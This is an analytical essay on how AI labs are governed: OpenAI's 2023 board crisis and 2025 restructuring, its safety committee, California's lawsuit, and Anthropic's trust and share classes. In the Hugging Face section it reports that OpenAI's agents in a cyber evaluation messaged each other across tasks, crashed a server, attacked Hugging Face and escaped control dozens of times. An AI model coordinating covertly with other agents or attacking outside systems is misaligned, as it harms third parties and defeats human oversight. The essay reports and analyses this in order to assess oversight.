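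Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, became a director. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in 2024. Altman returned to the board in March 2024.

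### What money explains and what the board got wrong

Every step was lawful. Employees were free to resign, Microsoft was free to hire them, and the old directors approved the new board. But the directors approved it because otherwise the company would have lost almost all its employees. The people the board depended on had reversed its decision and removed most of the directors who made it, so this was an override even if the decision was a bad one.

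Financial dependence explains why the threat to leave was so effective. A mass resignation is usually hard to carry out because few people can find an equally good job in the same week. Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, and its computers and licence would have let them continue much the same work. The board could have kept legal control over what remained of the company. According to the staff's letter, directors had told executives that letting the company collapse would be consistent with the mission. That may have been true, but a board that controls a company without staff has little influence over how anyone develops AI.

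The share sale is less informative. It gave employees a reason to want Altman back, but so did loyalty to him, fear for their projects and pressure from colleagues. Because about nine in ten employees signed the letter, it would be hard to separate these motives even by comparing people with large and small holdings.

The directors also made mistakes unrelated to money. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. In its March 2024 summary of the findings, OpenAI accepted that the old board had acted within its discretion, but criticised the directors for moving quickly, without a full inquiry, and for not warning important stakeholders or letting Altman answer their concerns. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about product safety, the pace of development or finances. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the directors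 who commissioned it owed their seats to Altman's return.

Toner later gave the examples that the original statement lacked. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. If she is right, WilmerHale separated trust from safety too sharply, because directors who cannot rely on what managers tell them have little real authority over safety, even if they have formal authority.

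If the directors had published those complaints, with documents, on the Friday, more employees might have hesitated. Instead, they relied heavily on evidence from Sutskever and Murati, who had both changed sides by Monday. Sutskever testified in 2025 that the process had been rushed and that the board was inexperienced.

The board probably had so little support from employees because of its own conduct, and it could not hold out without them because OpenAI depended on Microsoft. A better-prepared board might have won, though it would still have had to raise money from investors who wanted Altman back. Toner and McCauley concluded in 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had an interest in that conclusion because it plays down their own mistakes, but what investors did next supports it.

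### Financing with conditions attached

Altman's reinstatement left the nonprofit's legal powers intact, and investors now knew that its directors might use them. Investors reportedly balked at nonprofit control after his dismissal, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. In 2024, OpenAI began planning to remove that control.

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Investors could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not convert into a for-profit within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. If the nonprofit's board had refused to restructure, the company could therefore have lost $20 billion in investment, which is 20,000 times the maximum civil penalty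 under California's SB 53.

These terms are better evidence of economic pressure than anything from November 2023, because they show what investors wanted, how much money depended on it and by when. It is less clear that investors needed the nonprofit to lose control altogether. OpenAI proposed that in December 2024, in a plan for a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that ran charitable programmes. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Claims Journal (2026) reports that SoftBank still finalised a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring. Investors therefore seem to have cared more about uncapped shares than about ending the nonprofit's control.

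The attorneys general of Delaware and California were probably decisive in OpenAI's change of plan. The Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI revised its proposal after "engagement and prompting" by both offices. The department has an interest in claiming credit, but it did have leverage because it could have taken the nonprofit to court. It spent more than a year on its review and used an independent financial adviser. Campaigners wanted the states to go further. *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked California to halt the restructuring and argued for moving the charitable assets to independent nonprofits.

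### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The table draws on a comparison in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics who opposed the original plan.

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
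|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Safety and security decisions, and the choice of directors |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| What is its financial stake? | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, plus a warrant for more shares |

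The conditions are in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a similar statement from Delaware. The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, through a special class of shares, and can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or create new shares that carry a vote on directors.

Other shareholders can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain explains that this takes a two-thirds vote and cannot affect more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes match financial stakes and the Foundation votes its 26 per cent against a removal, the removal would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 20 per cent, five-sixths would be enough. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, so investors could remove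 a director for putting the mission first but could not install their own candidate.

On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director may not argue for a release because the quarter's sales depend on it, but could still argue that the mission requires the release because OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of less careful companies. This argument resembles Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge to pause. OpenAI has also not publicly explained which decisions it counts as matters of safety and security, so the rule's scope is unclear.

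The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is responsible for those decisions. OpenAI formed it in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and he left it that September. Under the memorandum, the SSC must remain a committee of the Foundation's board, and a contract must give it an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The SSC's chair may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as the PBC's directors. Neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority is public.

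The attorneys general did little about the overlap between the boards. They gave the Foundation a year to have one director, besides the committee's chair, who did not also sit on the PBC's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties, and the PBC's own compliance officer helps provide that training.

The memorandum ends only if both sides agree, and disputes about it go to a court in San Francisco. California must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a reduction in its own rights. These terms would make an override slower and more visible, but they set no fixed penalties and do not let the attorney general block a particular release.

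The settlement also gave the Foundation a financial reason to favour growth. The Foundation's warrant pays out if the PBC's shares rise at least tenfold within 15 years. Its 26 per cent stake was worth $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion. If the company issued no new shares, its value would have to reach $5 trillion, a rise of about 17 per cent a year. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the SSC towards speed. A single two-month delay would hardly affect the chance of reaching a target 15 years away, but regular delays might.

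The restructuring meets the four conditions for a legitimate correction better than the events of 2023 did. OpenAI announced it, the nonprofit's board was entitled to approve it, and objectors changed the result. The board's reason for approving it is open to doubt, because the directors had to judge what was best for the mission while $20 billion depended on their decision.

### The safety committee's first year

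The best evidence that the SSC has real authority is its chair's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its charitable origins. The chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had often caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review (Not For Private Gain, 2026). He also said that it had met no pushback.

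The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. The testimony did not establish which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether a competitor was about to launch. Still, two formal requests are more than most company safety bodies can show, and Kolter gave his account under oath.

He was then the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are OpenAI customers, to both boards. Critics complained that OpenAI had still not appointed a second director to the Foundation's board alone. On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI. His appointment answers the complaint about the deadline and makes the version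 in Not For Private Gain's September report out of date.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still also serve on the PBC's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year. It also alleges self-dealing, citing a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. These shareholdings do not prove that anyone voted badly. The Foundation's power to remove PBC directors is a weak threat because most of the people who would have to use it would be removing themselves or their colleagues.

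Staffing may be a more serious weakness. SSC members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants and had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

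The memorandum requires the PBC to provide, free of charge, the services and staff that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement between the two. So if the committee lacks staff, the terms of the settlement are not the cause. Nobody has reported that the PBC refused a request, and quite possibly the Foundation never made one. In that case, the Foundation would have failed to use its power rather than been overridden. Overlapping boards make that failure more likely, because the same people would have to make the request and cover its cost.

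Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. Critics have made too much of this change. Charities describe their missions in annual tax filings, as Claims Journal notes, and a filing can change without affecting the legal mission. The memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and even Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, rated OpenAI as compliant on this point. The removal is a bad sign about OpenAI's priorities, but it did not reduce the SSC's powers.

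### Two safety frameworks

OpenAI has two documents on dangerous capabilities, and they differ in how much they promise and in what happens if the company breaks them. The Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, is its own policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to develop further or release. The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, exists to comply with the European Union's code of practice for AI and with SB 53, under which breaking it can bring penalties. Not For Private Gain identifies these differences:

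| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cyber or AI research | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Internal safety advisers | Judge threats, thresholds and safeguards | No such role |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

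Not For Private Gain calls the newer document watered down and says it casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to whatever it omits. A less suspicious explanation is that a lawyer would advise a company to promise as little as possible in the document that carries penalties, even if the company meant to do more. Whatever the motive, the state can most easily enforce the weaker promises, and OpenAI can abandon the stronger ones at less legal risk.

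The older framework was also out of date. OpenAI had said it would review the document at least once a year, but 17 months after the last revision the text did not mention the split between the Foundation and the PBC. It contained no safeguards for models with critical capabilities because OpenAI planned to write those before any model reached that level. In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as critical in cyber capability without updating the text first. It had promised an update in August and had described protections for Astra, but an SSC member who wanted to object to those protections had no agreed standard to compare them with.

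The newer framework also led to a complaint. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, but had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### What the committee knew about Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during internal testing rather than with a release. The SSC's remit covers development as well as deployment, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the warning signs.

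According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Monitoring software that reads models' reasoning was not running on these tests. The attack took place the following weekend, and OpenAI did not realise for about a week that its own models were responsible.

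The SSC's chair has a right to the information that reaches the PBC's directors. This helps when managers tell the board about a danger but would rather the committee not hear of it, but not when employees think a warning is unimportant and tell no director. Staff who worked for the committee and could read incident logs might have noticed the pattern, although specialists with full access missed it for weeks.

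The record therefore suggests that oversight was weak, but not that the SSC was overruled. No evidence has emerged that the committee asked for the tests to stop and was refused, or that managers hid the incidents from it. Afterwards OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation and paused some of its training, a pause that OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says came "at a real competitive cost". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would work inside the company to evaluate its models and safeguards.

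The PBC must publish a report on the mission at least once a year, and the first could answer some of these questions. Not For Private Gain asked the PBC to explain in it when the SSC had used its powers and how the SSC had learned of incidents. No report had appeared by September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by mid-November, more than a year after the restructuring. The memorandum gives no exact due date, so OpenAI may dispute that the report is late.

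### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such cases.

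OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. In a statement to the Associated Press for *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling that office and answering its subpoenas mostly with public material. No court has ruled on either account.

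Bonta alleges that economic pressure for growth weakened safety, but this has not been proven so far. Proving it would take internal records of people choosing speed over a precaution they knew they needed. A lawsuit can force a company to produce such records, which outside critics cannot do.

The state's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not breach of the 2025 memorandum. The complaint's introduction does not mention the memorandum, although the state could still use OpenAI's promises in it as evidence. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, but it could reach a much larger sum by counting misleading statements or affected users instead. The orders Bonta wants would probably matter more to OpenAI, since they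 could force it to change how it tests models and to surrender profits.

As the official who supervises charities in California, he could instead have accused the Foundation's directors of failing in their duty to the mission. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) records that a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups had urged him in May to revisit the agreement. A claim against the directors would require a court to examine what the SSC knew and whether it did its job. The two claims he chose concern OpenAI's treatment of the public, and the state could win both without establishing whether the committee knew about the incidents.

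## Share classes, trusts and charters that protect a company's oversight

OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of safety decisions in 2025 mainly because two attorneys general pressed for it, six years after the company began selling stakes to investors. Founders can also write protections into a company's charter at the start, before any investor has the right to object. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, did this. Their first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a committee that would later choose some of the directors, and which became the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023.

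Several legal devices can help protect a company's oversight: public benefit status, special shares, purpose trusts, supermajority rules and staggered terms. Each blocks or slows one or two ways of overriding that oversight but leaves others open. Anthropic has adopted all five, and its sale of shares to the public in November 2026 made it the largest company to try them.

### Public benefit status

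When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it noted that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of an ordinary company, and argued that all the main forms of accountability in company law therefore push directors towards shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance those interests with the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects and a public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's charter states that benefit as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

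This protects careful directors, who can delay a product without having to show that shareholders will eventually gain, but it does little to restrain careless ones. Under Delaware law, a balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. A board that read worrying test results and released the model anyway would probably meet this standard.

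The people affected by a PBC's decisions cannot sue over how its directors balance competing interests, because the directors owe them no legal duty. Only shareholders can sue, and they must own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough where that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made a lawsuit much easier to bring. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 2 per cent was worth about $19 billion, whereas a shareholder now needs only about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. A charity could qualify, but so could a hedge fund that thinks the directors care too much about safety, since shareholders' returns are one of the interests directors must balance. Courts would defer to the directors in either case.

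Public benefit status is also fairly easy to drop. Since 2020 Delaware has required only a simple majority of the voting power to do so, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Shareholders can change the stated benefit too. Willison (2026) found in Anthropic's filings that the 2021 version referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The later wording is arguably better for safety, but shareholders could use the same procedure to weaken it. Directors of a public benefit corporation can't claim that the law requires them to put profit first, but shareholders can still replace them or rewrite their mandate.

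### A special share and a trust to hold it

Anthropic created a new class of stock, Class T, in 2023 to stop investors from replacing directors. The holder of this stock elects and removes some of the board, and other shareholders have no vote on those seats, however many shares they buy. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar class of shares, which lets it elect and remove the whole board of OpenAI's public benefit corporation.

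A special share gives its holder no direct power over the company's decisions. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the LTBT cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, and replace them if they changed their minds. That could take weeks, which may be too slow to stop a model release that managers can carry out in an afternoon.

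The share also needs a reliable holder. An individual might sell it or take a job with an investor, so Anthropic gave it to a trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves a goal and has no beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed it as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain how it works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company pursues its mission as well as profit.

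Delaware law lets the trust agreement decide who can enforce that duty. Anthropic's agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of shareholders that have held a large enough stake for long enough. The public has no such right, so if the trustees lost interest in safety, only the company they oversee and those shareholders could take them to court.

One critic feared that investors could use this right to control the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the critic's study of the company's charter, reports later advice that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. This is mostly reassuring, but the rules mention profit as well as the mission, so an investor could claim that a very cautious trustee had broken them.

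Anthropic's board chose the original five trustees, and sitting trustees elect their successors. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, who cannot veto the choice. Each trustee serves a one-year term. Among the European regulators that Hanretty and Koop studied, the most common way to remove someone was to let their term run out, and a one-year term allows this every year. At Anthropic, the other trustees decide whether to renew a term, which is much safer than leaving the decision to the chief executive, but a longer term would protect a dissenting trustee better.

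### The trust's slow start

The trust would gain the right to elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic chose this gradual approach because it wanted room to correct an experimental design and thought a young company worked best with few people to consult. Under the charter, the trust would gain the right to elect a third director on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had reportedly raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, so the trust probably became entitled to elect a majority at some point in 2025.

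Anthropic's trust took longer to get a majority on the company's board. The trust appointed its first director, Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause when it announced on 14 April 2026 that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority.

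Outsiders could not easily tell who belonged to this majority. Ewan Kingston, a philosopher who teaches business ethics, first counted Chris Liddell, a former White House official who had joined the board in February. He later thought Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister. The difference matters because a majority that includes the president is a weak check on management. Kreps left the board on 22 May, less than six weeks after the announcement. By Kingston's count, the trust had chosen only three of the six remaining directors.

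The trust also had vacancies. Jason Matheny, who ran the research institute RAND, left in December 2023. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, left in April 2024. The study of the charter criticized the trust for not replacing either of them. In mid-2026 Kingston could find only three trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. He may have missed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge whose appointment Anthropic had announced.

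These are serious people, but none of them specializes in keeping AI systems under human control. Zvi, who read the prospectus closely, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trust was slow in these years to fill seats it was entitled to fill, even though nobody overrode it, and a charter cannot prevent such delays.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly in October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The share sale was the largest on record, according to WBUR's *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (2026). The company now has five share classes, described in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The public buys Class A, the ordinary shares, which carry one vote each. The trust holds Class T, which elects four of the seven directors after the listing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens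 at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Class F is a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Founder LLC owns this share, and each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has one vote in the company. Any four can therefore decide how the share is voted, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. New share issues cannot dilute its voting power, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

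Financial Express reports that the founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them another 1.6 per cent of the total vote. If they all vote the same way, they control about 61 per cent.

Class N is mainly for business partners, including Amazon and Google. It carries no general votes, though it usually converts to Class A if a partner sells it to an unrelated buyer. Class E gives employees other than the co-founders votes on a few special matters but no share of the profits. Zvi reports that employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

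| Who | What they hold | Whom they can elect or remove | Who can outvote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trustees | One Class T share | Four of the seven directors | Nobody, in elections for those four seats |
| The seven co-founders | One Class F share, plus their own Class A shares | In effect, the other three directors | Nobody, on general matters |
| Public shareholders | Class A shares | Nobody without the founders' support | The founders |
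| Other employees | Class E shares, and any Class A shares they own | Nobody without the founders' support | The founders, on general matters |
| Amazon, Google and other partners | Class N shares | Nobody | They have no general votes |
| The board | One vote per director | The chief executive | The trust, by replacing four directors |

Zvi warns that one of the four Class T seats works differently from the others, which may be connected with Kingston's puzzle about Daniela Amodei. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq classifies Anthropic as a controlled company and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Amodei on the committee that nominates directors.

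The last device, staggered terms, will apply only after most of the founders have gone and the Class F share has ended. The directors will then be divided into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. With seven directors, each group would have two or three members, so an investor who won every vote would still need two annual elections to replace a majority. This delay gives directors time to finish their work and the public time to notice a takeover. It does not protect against pressure that works within days, as the staff's threat to leave OpenAI did in 2023.

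### Who can overrule the trust

The easier it is for shareholders to abolish the trust, the less secure its right to elect directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that most changes to the trust would need the trustees' consent, but that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without that consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. Morley and colleagues call this shareholder power a failsafe against the trustees' actions.

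Under the charter in force in 2024, Anthropic needed both the shareholders' supermajority and the approval of at least 75 per cent of the directors to change the trust's powers through the charter. That meant four directors on a board of five and would mean six on a board of seven, so two directors loyal to the trust could block a change on either board. This protection therefore began well before the trust had a board majority. It did not cover the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published.

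Accounts of the shareholders' threshold differ. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), a partly automated reference site, gives 75 per cent until November 2025, with an alternative route through majorities of the founders' stock and the investors' preferred stock. Other accounts give 85 per cent, which is probably the later rule in the pre-listing charter, since Anthropic had promised that the threshold would rise. Zvi, writing about the prospectus itself, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. His account is the better evidence for the listed company, but it leaves open what share of the employees' votes the founders would need.

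Under either rule, outside investors probably cannot end the trust without the founders. If votes under an 85 per cent rule were counted as they are on general matters, everyone except the founders would have less than 39 per cent. The founders would start with 61 per cent and need about three-fifths of the remaining votes. If Zvi is right, they need no outside investors. The power to end the trust has therefore shifted towards the founders, whom the trust is supposed to oversee.

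### What the design does well

Investors cannot dismiss the trust's directors, which is an achievement in a company of this size. A fund that bought a tenth of the Class A shares to demand faster releases would have no vote on four of the seven seats and would lose any contest over the other three. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but their shares are non-voting, so they could not vote with the fund. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so delaying a release would not cost them money.

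The structure also seems to have cost Anthropic little when it went public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Anthropic then priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had sought, and they opened at $111.50. Investors might have paid more for shares with real voting power, but many were willing to buy without it. Founders of other AI companies will find it harder to claim that investors would never accept such terms.

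Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School defend a different feature, investors' power to get rid of the trust. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes their view that this power makes the trust workable. They argue that guardians whom nobody can remove may go too far, provoke a revolt and harm their own cause, while guardians who know they can lose their positions will use their power in moderation. Fried cites OpenAI's directors in 2023, whose actions left the company with the same chief executive and fewer people worried about safety.

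His argument is persuasive for small disputes. In a large one, trustees who back down whenever investors strongly object provide little oversight, even if nobody ever removes them. Fried and Reiter also wrote before the public prospectus came out. If founders and employees now hold the power to overrule the trust, that power will restrain the trustees more when they upset management than when they upset outside investors. Fried himself says that the arrangement is untested and that he would want to see it work for 10 or 15 years.

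### Protection from investors but not from founders

Class F protects the founders' judgement from investors, which is useful for safety as long as the founders want to be careful. But because the founders run the company, they feel pressure from competitors more directly than shareholders do, and they can face it even if every investor is patient. Zvi reads the prospectus as presenting AI that helps to build better AI as Anthropic's core business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Managers who believe this warning have a strong reason to resist a delay.

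Each founder also kept about 240 million shares after the listing, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge reduces their personal interest in the share price, but a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want a high price.

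On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later, news came that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, which suggests that he meant it. But an independent check is meant for cases where the founders want to go ahead and someone else thinks they should not, and his promise would not bind him or the other founders in such a case.

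The secrecy of the trust agreement made the design harder to judge. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published on his website AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. He thought that even a well-meant agreement could easily leave the trustees powerless, because the trust's purpose was to act against people with enormous incentives. By contrast, Meta's Oversight Board (2023) has put its trust agreement and amendments on its website. Publishing an agreement lets outsiders find the weak clauses before a crisis, though it does not make the trust strong. Anthropic disclosed its share classes in its prospectus, three years after it began citing the trust as a reason to have confidence in the company.

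The trustees' access to information is probably a bigger problem than their voting power. They can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but Anthropic can refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Those exceptions are reasonable, but the right to request information helps trustees only if they know what to ask for. All five original trustees had led other organisations, most of them in full-time jobs, and the agreement makes them dependent on the company for resources. If trustees learn about a model mainly from the managers who want to release it, they have little real authority over the release, despite their formal authority over the board.

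The trust is also one step further from the work than the board is. In 2024 it had a right to notice of certain major actions, including five days' warning before a transfer of shares carrying half or more of the votes. That warning would help it stop a takeover, but the trustees learn of a safety decision only if someone tells them. The board's safety and risk committee is best placed to do so. At the time of the listing, the committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom comes from AI research. A small permanent staff with technical training and access to test results would probably help the trust more than a fifth director would. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* now lets the trust request outside reviews, which partly addresses this problem.

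### Two companies whose owners kept the last word

DeepMind's founders sought protection after they had sold their company. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never named. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. Responsibility for ethical review went to a board made up mostly of senior Google executives.

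DeepMind had no special share, trust or charter rule that could have forced Google to agree. It also had little money of its own. Most of its revenue came from other parts of Google's group, and in 2019 its parent wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Its leaders could have resigned, but they could not have taken the models or computers with them.

Google had paid for DeepMind every year, and few owners would give up control of such a valuable laboratory. That is enough to explain the refusal, without pressure from a rival or an impatient investor. Competition probably had more to do with Google's decision to merge DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in April 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. By then DeepMind had no legal means to resist.

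The founders of Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker, did obtain protection when they sold the company to Unilever in 2000. Gioino describes how Unilever accepted an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold Unilever shares from their pension funds. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, which the board had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business.

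Unilever made the decision without the directors, and didn't have to dismiss them, because it still controlled the contracts. The directors had a secure right to sit on the board but could not be sure that their decisions would be carried out. The same could happen at an AI company if a protected board voted to delay a model and managers still supplied it to a partner under an older agreement.

Fried and Reiter count Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic as the only three companies that have given mission guardians power over investors. Three cases are too few to show how often the arrangement fails, but in the two that reached a crisis, the guardians lost even though their legal positions were secure.

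### When staff, computers and cash can leave

If the trust's four directors voted to hold back a new model for six months and the founders disagreed, the founders could not remove them with their Class F share alone. Anthropic could also afford the delay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised roughly $105 billion more from the listing and a private sale of shares. Its purchases and leases due within a year come to $69.8 billion, less than a third of the combined total. This money protects the company because investors cannot take it back, whereas OpenAI's investors could have done so in 2024.

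This protection is temporary, however. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. The company can pay only if its revenue keeps growing or investors provide more capital. Much of the spending is due whether or not Anthropic uses the computers, so managers who oppose a delay could point to bills of almost $6 billion a month. The true cost of waiting would be much lower, because existing models would still earn money and use many of those computers. Still, over several years the directors would have to consider what lenders and new investors thought of them, even though neither group could vote them out.

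Companies that supply computing power have a similar influence. Amazon and Google have no general votes at Anthropic, but the company plans to spend more than $100 billion with each of them. A long contract makes it harder for a supplier to withdraw during a dispute, but the supplier can ask for any terms it wants when the contract comes up for renewal.

No share class can keep employees from leaving, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision without a vote by threatening to quit. Anthropic's Class E share gives employees a formal way to take part in a similar decision. A recorded vote under known rules is an improvement in that it is slower and more open than threats made over a weekend. But it could also make an override easier, since the founders would only have to win the vote, not persuade almost everyone to risk their jobs. Much depends on which employees have pledged shares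 to charity, and on whether they care more about the mission than their colleagues do.

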